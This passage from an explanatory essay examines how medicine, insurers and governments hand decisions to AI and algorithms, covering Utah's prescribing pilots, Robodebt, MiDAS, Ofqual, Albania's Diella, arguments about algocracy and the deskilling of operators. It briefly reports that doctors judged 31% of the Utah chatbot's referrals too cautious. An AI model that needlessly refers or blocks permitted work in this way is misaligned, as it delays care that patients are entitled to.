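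In China, Xinge Tao and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a narrower job in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. The chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a summary for the doctor, who still made the diagnosis. In a randomised trial with about 2,000 patients, the chatbot cut the average consultation from 4.4 minutes to 3.1.

### Patients on paper

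Language models look much more impressive in tests on written cases. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose such cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues also found, in other fields, that people with an AI adviser often do worse than the AI alone.

In a written case, somebody has already done much of the work by examining the patient, picking out the relevant facts and putting them in order. To test how much this matters, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked them to decide what was wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%, no better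 than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the models' suggestions.

All these studies used models that are now old. Newer models may produce better questions, but a higher score on written cases would not show whether they do. The Kenyan trial is more informative because real patients gave incomplete accounts, and the result depended on whether the officer acted on the advice.

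### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Machines make some treatment decisions because those decisions must be made quickly or repeated constantly. For decades, implanted defibrillators have detected dangerous heart rhythms and delivered shocks without human approval, because the patient could die before a doctor arrived. Newer insulin pumps use a sensor under the skin to adjust the dose every few minutes. In a six-month trial by Sue Brown and colleagues (2019), the share of time that blood sugar was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% for people using such a system and stayed at 59% for the comparison group.

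American law limits prescribing to licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an office that can temporarily waive state rules so companies can test AI. The first medical test was of Doctronic's chatbot, which renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. It went live in January 2026 and, according to Fierce Healthcare, covered 191 common drugs, none addictive enough to count as controlled substances.

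The chatbot checks the patient's identity and prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. If anything is unclear, it passes the case to a doctor. State officials told Fortune (2026) that they wanted to reduce costs, keep patients from running out of medicine and ease doctors' workloads, especially in rural areas. They did not claim that doctors were renewing prescriptions badly. Renewals are also not especially complex. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state began with them because the task is narrow.

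In the pilot's first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, so the chatbot only advises. In the second, the chatbot can send renewals directly, and a doctor checks them soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check a random sample. After three months the pilot was still in its first phase, despite headlines in January that AI was prescribing drugs.

In the first data, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to doctors, TechTarget reported. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* adds that doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious. At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, the chatbot would recommend 720 renewals, and doctors would want more information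 before approving about 65 of them. It would also make about 87 referrals that doctors considered too cautious.

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that Doctronic's own data from before the launch showed agreement with doctors in more than 99% of cases. The pilot's lower figure is not necessarily alarming, because doctors also disagree with one another. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that state officials prepared for Utah's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the chatbot about as often as they agreed with one another. Doctronic analysed the disputed cases itself and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most, according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody reported a serious safety incident to the state in the first three months.

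Many doctors were unconvinced. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the medical board urged the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That applies only to the first phase, and the board was worried about what came next. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards.

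The state did tighten the terms. Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but under the revised agreement it needs 250 in each group of drugs. A good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence about psychiatric medicines. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

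### A first prescription for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system from the company Nolla Health start new treatments. Adults with mild or moderate acne submit photographs of their face and answer questions, and the system chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It cannot prescribe tablets, and it must turn away patients who are pregnant, are under 18 or have severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives the starting price as $4.99 a month.

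Oversight loosens in stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards. After that, doctors check a sample each week. The state describes stricter rules, under which two doctors must approve each early prescription, and doctors and the system must agree at least 95% of the time before the company can apply to move to the next stage.

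Nolla cites a shortage of care as its reason. Its chief executive, Luis Wenus, said AI matters most when it helps people get care they would otherwise go without, and the company hopes to free dermatologists to see patients at risk of skin cancer. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier use.

The early stages include enough patients to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the system seriously harmed 3% of patients, the chance of seeing no such case among the first 100 would be 0.97^100, or about 5%, so a clean record would make a rate that high unlikely. But if it harmed one patient in 1,000, the first 100 patients would most likely include none, and so would the next 500. Utah's main protection is therefore its choice of a condition and treatments where a mistake seldom does much damage, and a similar record with heart drugs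 would be far less reassuring.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the system is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The state says its pilots do not interfere with the federal agency's authority. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, even if no doctor saw it beforehand.

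### Seventeen days in a nursing home

An insurer can end a treatment by no longer paying for it, without making any medical decision. In the United States, many people over 65 get their Medicare benefits through private insurers, which receive a fixed sum for each member and keep what they do not spend. A patient may need weeks of nursing home care after a stroke or a broken hip, and the insurer decides how many weeks to cover.

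UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with millions of earlier patients. Suppose it predicts 17 days because similar patients went home after 17 days on average, though some needed 10 days and others 30. The average may be useful for planning beds, but it is a poor reason to stop paying for a particular patient on day 17. Past lengths of stay are also an imperfect measure of need, since earlier patients may have left when their money ran out rather than when they had recovered.

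In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the predictions. STAT had reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. It says nH Predict is a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and that coverage depends on Medicare's rules and the terms of the member's plan.

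The most quoted allegation, that the program has an error rate of 90%, rests on the claim that patients who appealed won more than nine times in ten. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 1,000 denials lead to about two appeals, and those two are weak evidence about the other 998, partly because the people who appeal probably have the strongest cases. A high success rate on appeal is still a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how often the program is wrong overall.

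In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a court can consider whether the company kept that promise. He did not decide whether the allegations are true.

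A US Senate subcommittee found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the company automated more of its reviews. The timing fits the families' account, but the rise could also have come from managers deciding to spend less rather than from the program.

### Paying a company to find waste

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, rarely requires doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial of this requirement, called prior authorisation, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to check requests for a short list of treatments that officials consider open to waste or fraud, including some nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery. A doctor can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim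 before Medicare pays. If the AI recommends refusal, a qualified clinician must make the decision.

Medicare gives cost as the reason, citing an estimate that it spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no benefit. It pays the companies a share of the money they save, adjusted for the quality of their work. Critics object that this rewards companies for refusals, including wrong ones. Clinicians must confirm each refusal, but they work for the companies, which earn more when refusals are confirmed.

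An organisation can sometimes change a rule instead of reviewing more cases, as Medicare did with one item on the list, skin substitutes, which cover wounds that will not heal. Spending on them rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, largely because of how Medicare set the price. From 2026 it paid a flat rate for most of them, a change that needed no AI, and expected spending to fall by nearly 90%.

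California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. AI may still approve care by itself. The difference makes sense because a wrongful denial can leave a sick person untreated, which is worse than an insurer paying for unnecessary care. The law's sponsors said they were concerned about errors, particularly wrongful denials made by programs without knowledge of the patient.

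The law does not cover everyone in the state. It would not have protected patients like those in the Minnesota case, because federal rules largely govern private Medicare plans. Those rules also require a health professional to review such denials. Human decisions can be very quick, however. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed refusals of more than 300,000 claims over two months after a program flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the program used simple sorting rather than AI and mostly handled low-cost tests that patients had already had.

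## Which government decisions do machines make, and with what results?

Mistakes by a government's machines are harder to escape than those by a company's, because a customer can leave an insurer that refuses too many claims but a taxpayer can't choose another tax office. A government may let a program apply a rule to a person, for example by working out whether a family qualifies for a benefit. It may use a program to inform policy, for example by estimating what a higher benefit would cost. Or it may let a program choose the policy, for example by deciding whether to raise the benefit.

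Nearly all the decisions governments have delegated to machines so far involve applying rules to people, and much of this works well enough to attract little attention. Estonia uses its population register to work out which benefits new parents can have, and offers those benefits without waiting for an application. Programs may also improve on officials' choices. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and colleagues estimated that an algorithm for deciding where to settle refugees could raise their employment by roughly 40% to 70%, compared with officials' placements in the United States and Switzerland. Like the study of bail in New York, this was a simulation using past records.

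The best-documented cases are failures, because courts and inquiries examined them in detail. They are useful for understanding why such programs go wrong, but a poor guide to how often they do.

### A thousand dollars every fortnight

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in social security. Australia pays benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals. Robodebt compared the two sets of records. When they did not match and the person could not explain the difference, the program spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

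Suppose a student earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then loses her job and claims a benefit from January to June. She correctly reports no income while on the benefit. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and counts A$1,000 as her income in each one. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. An income of A$1,000 would cut it by 0.6 × A$850 = A$510, so the program calculates that she received A$510 too much in each of 13 fortnights. She gets a bill for A$6,630, although she owes nothing.

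Averaging is accurate only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, explained in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. They are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of a year. The commission notes that the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so some people had to find payslips from years earlier to prove the program wrong.

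ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, claimed from more than 400,000 people. The government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023), and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some victims went without food and some died by suicide. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in further compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. By then the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

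Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement he issued as prime minister in July 2023, quotes the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that she had expected to find out how the government came to rely on such a "patently unreliable methodology", and remarked on how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal. Officials had received warnings about its legality. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the commission described a scheme known from its inception to be inconsistent with social security law.

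The program did its division correctly, and a clerk applying the same rule would have reached the same A$1,000. The fault lay in the rule and in the officials who kept it. Automation increased the volume. The department had checked about 20,000 cases a year by hand, and at its busiest the new scheme sent about that many letters a week. Robodebt also began as a budget measure, so it is an example of delegating decisions to save money rather than to cope with complexity.

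### Silence as a confession

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. From October 2013 until the summer of 2015, a system called MiDAS compared what unemployed people and their employers had told the state. If the records differed, it sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that they no longer used. If no answer came within ten days, the system could find the person guilty of fraud without an employee reading the case. One method was to spread a worker's wages evenly over three months, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took some of it from people's wages and tax refunds.

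When the state later reviewed the 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided alone, it found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%. This is a better measure of error than the 90% error rate alleged against UnitedHealth's program, because the state reviewed all of these cases, not only those that people had appealed. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

Some of this failure was due to the machine. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which an investigator can sometimes detect by talking to the claimant and the employer. MiDAS had only two conflicting records and a form that nobody had filled in. But people chose to treat an unanswered form as an admission of fraud, and the state also overturned many findings that its staff had helped make.

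### Repaying everything

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a program to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores, and that staff could not see why a case had scored high. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax authority.

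After that, the families' treatment depended mainly on human decisions. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back when parents had made a small mistake or could not prove that they had paid their share of the childcare costs. A mother who had received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of her share might have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. Officials also wrongly labelled many parents as deliberate cheats, which stopped them from repaying in affordable instalments.

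The scandal ruined thousands of families. The government resigned over it in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. Removing nationality from the program would have spread the investigations more fairly, but the families investigated would still have faced the same harsh rule.

### Grades without exams

Education was also on the 2007 list, and the most famous example comes from England. In spring 2020 the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep grades in line with earlier years. Schools sent Ofqual a predicted grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. For large classes, Ofqual's algorithm ignored the predicted grades. It worked out a spread of grades from the school's recent results, adjusted for how the pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned those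 grades to pupils in rank order.

If the algorithm predicts that a class of 20 will earn two A grades, the pupils ranked first and second get them, and the pupil ranked third gets a B at best, however good she is. If it predicts one failure, the pupil ranked last fails, even if the teacher thought everyone would pass.

Ofqual had a good reason to distrust the teachers' predictions, which would have raised the share of A-levels (the exams English pupils take at 18) graded A or A* from about 25% to about 38%. The algorithm held the share to about 28%, but lowered 39% of the teachers' grades to do so. Past results predict grades poorly in very small classes, so Ofqual relied partly or entirely on the teachers for those classes. This favoured private schools, where classes are often smaller. Pupils protested, and four days after the A-level results came out, the government let them keep their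 teachers' grade if it was higher.

The algorithm stopped grades from rising, as the government had asked. But it made a pupil's grade depend on how older pupils at the same school had done, and even with better statistics, Ofqual could not have known how that pupil would have performed in an exam that never took place.

Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands turned to programs because they wanted to catch more overpayments than staff could look for by hand, and England did so because it needed a substitute for exams within months. None of these four governments turned to a program because individual decisions had become too complex for its staff.

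### What has Diella decided?

Albania appears to have gone much further. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take charge of public procurement, the government's purchases from private companies. TechRound reported that Diella would study bids and select the winners. Rama's reasons were speed and an end to corruption. Diella began as a chatbot on the government's public services website. Its avatar has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who told the German broadcaster DW that she had agreed to their use for the chatbot but that nobody had told her they would be used for a minister.

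A week after the announcement, the avatar addressed parliament from the chamber's screens. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," it said, according to DW. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reports that the cabinet's programme passed anyway, with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

More than a year later, the government has not credited Diella with awarding any contracts. In November 2026 Rama announced that Albania was ready to begin building its new procurement system. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the official account of his speech, reports him saying that Diella is still "being prepared" to help with each stage, from technical specifications to the assessment of bids. It also says that humans will still make the decisions. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement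 in the autumn of next year, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Diella's part in November was to present the plan in a video, as 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports.

Albania's Constitutional Court has also given Diella's ministerial title little legal meaning. Thirty-nine opposition members asked it to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that concern Diella. The court refused in October 2026, but Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that it warned that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. The court published its full reasons a month later. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren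 virtuale* (2026) explains that the court regards Diella as a data-processing program with no legal rights of its own, so the rules about who may be a minister do not apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions.

Even a working Diella might do little against corruption. Although the program can't be bribed, a corrupt official can write specifications that only one company meets, and the program will then correctly choose that company. The Albanian political scientist Lutfi Dervishi made a similar point about manipulated data in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril argues that a system nobody can audit would even make collusion safer, because officials could favour a bidder without leaving a trace. The public agency that built Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders,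 according to 24 Orë's *Diella, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, which cites reporting by the journalists' network OCCRP.

### An adviser in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has made the boldest plans for AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to link the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track their effects and suggest amendments. Officials expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster, but that is a forecast, and the speed would be a benefit only if the laws were no worse. Two months later the government announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, set out to automate all of its government's processes by 2027.

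In December 2026 the UAE, whose government is among the keenest on AI, limited AI by law to advising and assisting federal bodies. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports that the decree-law requires humans to review the decisions and recommendations AI generates, and forbids AI systems from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities. The law covers federal bodies, whereas Abu Dhabi's plan concerns the emirate's own administration.

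Other governments have introduced AI tools for the more modest task of sorting or summarising public opinion. British officials built a tool called Consult to sort the public's responses to proposed policies. TechRound reports that they used it in Scotland on a consultation about cosmetic treatments. Sorting can save weeks of work, but it also involves judgement. If a tool files an unusual objection under a common heading, ministers may never learn that anybody raised it. In 2023, Romania's prime minister introduced Ion, an "AI councillor" for summarising citizens' wishes, with a live conversation. Kayser-Bril notes that the conversation later turned out to have been staged, and that Ion's website had stopped responding by early 2025.

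### AI on the ballot

AI candidates have achieved even less. A Russian YouTuber started a petition in 2017 to put Alisa, a voice assistant, on the presidential ballot, but Kayser-Bril found no sign that he tried to register it. A New Zealand chatbot called SAM, which its makers presented as a future politician, became inactive in 2018, two years before the next election.

Two human candidates who promised to rely on AI did reach the ballot. Andrew Gray won 99 of about 36,000 votes in a parliamentary by-election in northern England in 2023. He planned to consult voters through Polis, software that finds points of agreement among large numbers of people, so his idea was closer to the "teams in networks" of 2007 than to a robot politician. In 2024 Victor Miller, who wanted a chatbot to make the mayor's decisions, won 327 of about 11,500 votes in Cheyenne, Wyoming, or under 3%. Unknown independents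 without AI often do just as badly, so these results are weak evidence of how voters would judge a serious candidate with the same plan.

In June 2025 Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults where AI should play a role. About seven in ten accepted at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, the kind of use that went wrong in Michigan, but most wanted AI to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country.

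People's answers depend on what the machine would replace, however. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked people whether they would give some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm. Across Europe, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of people in Britain were against. The answers may also reflect people's opinion of politicians, not just of algorithms. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people in many countries about AI, likewise found in 2025 that they tended to trust their chatbot more than their elected representatives. But people can trust a chatbot to explain a tax form without wanting it to set taxes. These surveys so far give little support to Sam Lehman-Wilzig's forecast that people will happily let machines run public policy.

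### Accurate but illegitimate

The Irish philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that rule by an AI system could be illegitimate even if the system made better policy than a parliament. He adapted an argument against rule by experts from the American philosopher David Estlund, who asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund held that knowing the right answers to political questions does not entitle people to rule, because other citizens can reasonably refuse to accept their authority.

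Danaher applied this to algorithms. In his view, a legitimate public decision needs a procedure that tends to produce good results and that citizens can understand and take part in. Some algorithms are too complicated for citizens to follow. Citizens then cannot check the reasons for a decision or argue against them, and they become subject to a process in which they have no say. Banning such programs would mean giving up their better results. Danaher doubted that it would be enough to add human reviewers, who may understand the program no better than anyone else, or to use technology to improve people's own understanding.

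A program can be hard to follow because it is too complicated or because the government keeps its workings secret. Robodebt was hard to follow because of secrecy, since anybody can understand division by 26. If every letter had shown the calculation, many recipients would have seen at once what was wrong with it. Publishing a model with billions of parameters would help recipients far less.

The usual reply to the objection that algorithms are opaque is that existing institutions are opaque too. Few citizens can follow the tax code, and cabinets meet in private. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people do not meet. A judge's stated reasons for a sentence may not be the real ones. Researchers can also test a program on thousands of invented cases, changing one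 fact at a time, which they cannot do with a judge.

This reply works against the demand that citizens understand every decision, which no large state could satisfy, but it works less well against the demand that they be able to contest decisions. People who don't understand the tax code can still appeal against a bill or vote out the government that sent it. Australia's royal commission questioned 115 witnesses about Robodebt, and they had to explain under oath why they had ignored the warnings. That accountability came years too late for many victims, but it was possible only because people had made the choices. If a government could truthfully say that it had followed a program nobody understood, there would be far less for an inquiry to examine. The same concern appears in a joke about Diella, "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot," quoted in an article from the Lowy Institute,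 an Australian think tank.

### Ten lives or two million hours

Letting a machine choose policy raises another difficulty, unrelated to opacity. Suppose that lowering a speed limit would save ten lives a year and add two million hours to drivers' journeys. A good program might forecast both numbers better than any ministry and calculate that drivers would spend an extra 200,000 hours on the road for each life saved, but no one can tell from traffic data whether that is too much. Governments often assign a monetary value to a life and to an hour of people's time. Once someone has chosen those values, a program can calculate whether the lower limit is worthwhile. People who disagree about the speed limit may be disagreeing about the values.

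The program could ask the public what it wants, but the public may not want any one thing. Condorcet, whose theorem shows how majorities can find the right answer to a factual question, also discovered this problem. Suppose a government has money to spend on hospitals, schools or tax cuts, and voters fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
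| A | Hospitals | Schools | Tax cuts |
| B | Schools | Tax cuts | Hospitals |
| C | Tax cuts | Hospitals | Schools |

Groups A and C prefer hospitals to schools, A and B prefer schools to tax cuts, and B and C prefer tax cuts to hospitals. Whatever the program chooses, two-thirds of voters would prefer the same alternative. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of turning voters' rankings into a consistent ranking for society can always meet a few mild conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and letting nobody dictate the result. Someone has to make another value judgment about which condition to give up.

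A program that learns from past cases needs a record of which answers were correct, as a lender has a record of who repaid. No such record exists for whether a country should have spent more on its hospitals, even if, as some philosophers believe, questions about values have true answers. The program's builders would have to supply the answers themselves, and the machine would then apply their values to everyone else.

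AI may still help people settle such disagreements themselves. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) built a language model that read the opinions of small groups in Britain on divisive questions, drafted statements that the members might all support, and revised them in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. The members judged the statements themselves, since the model had no right answer to find.

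## Does handing over decisions make people less competent and systems more complex?

Delegating decisions to machines can change both people's competence and the complexity of their systems, though both are treated as fixed in the argument from complexity. If people lose skills they no longer use, and machines make systems harder to run, delegation widens the competence gap it was meant to close. People would then have even more reason to delegate, and the 2007 forecast would come true partly because delegation had made the problem worse.

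### What the machine leaves behind

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can make people lose skill. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. They automate the tasks they understand, which are mostly routine, and leave the rest, including emergencies, to the operators, who then have harder work and less practice.

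An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching automatic controls may handle the plant like a novice, yet has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

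Bainbridge also reported a worry that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand. If so, the loss would become obvious only when those supervisors retired.

She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A plant that can stop at little cost should shut itself down when a fault occurs. But an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Her final irony was that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. An owner who automated to save on wages may be reluctant to pay for that training.

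### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly the Airbus A330 by hand, at night and at high altitude, while the captain rested. They only needed to hold the nose angle and engine power roughly steady, but the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, and he kept pulling the nose up for most of the fall. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

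The aircraft's design made the stall harder to recognise. A warning sounded for nearly a minute, then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computer rejected it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

French investigators reported in 2012 that neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The crash is therefore closer to what The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes, in which a novice never becomes good at a task because a machine does it. It is not a clear case of deskilling, which means losing an ability through lack of practice. Automation alone cannot explain the crash, because other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way and landed safely.

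Simulator studies suggest that pilots keep some skills better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots mostly flew well by hand, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

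But practice also affects hand-flying. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, who land far more often. Both groups normally fly with a lot of automation, so an airline may be able to preserve the skill by giving pilots more landings.

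### Do doctors find fewer polyps after using AI?

The most quoted recent evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems help by drawing a box on the screen around anything suspicious, but the doctor still decides what to do about it.

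In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

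Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the boxes become less attentive when there are none. But at the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it before, although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a comparison of two periods cannot rule out the effects of every other change.

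A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
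| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of attention may therefore be temporary. The trial could also have missed a small effect, because some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

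Evidence from longer use is also mixed. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. However, a published letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in those rooms as in the rooms with AI. The letter suggests that the AI's boxes may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. A cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small polyp, so the patients in the rooms without AI may also have been sicker, although the two groups were well matched on other measures.

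Training with AI may even improve unaided skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI with three who had learned without it. In their first 1,000 examinations after training, all without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. With three doctors in each group, one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference.

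The number of adenomas doctors find in their actual working conditions matters most to patients. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The figures compare whole hospitals before and after the AI arrived, so they should already include any early loss of skill. They do not show how well the doctors would perform if the AI failed.

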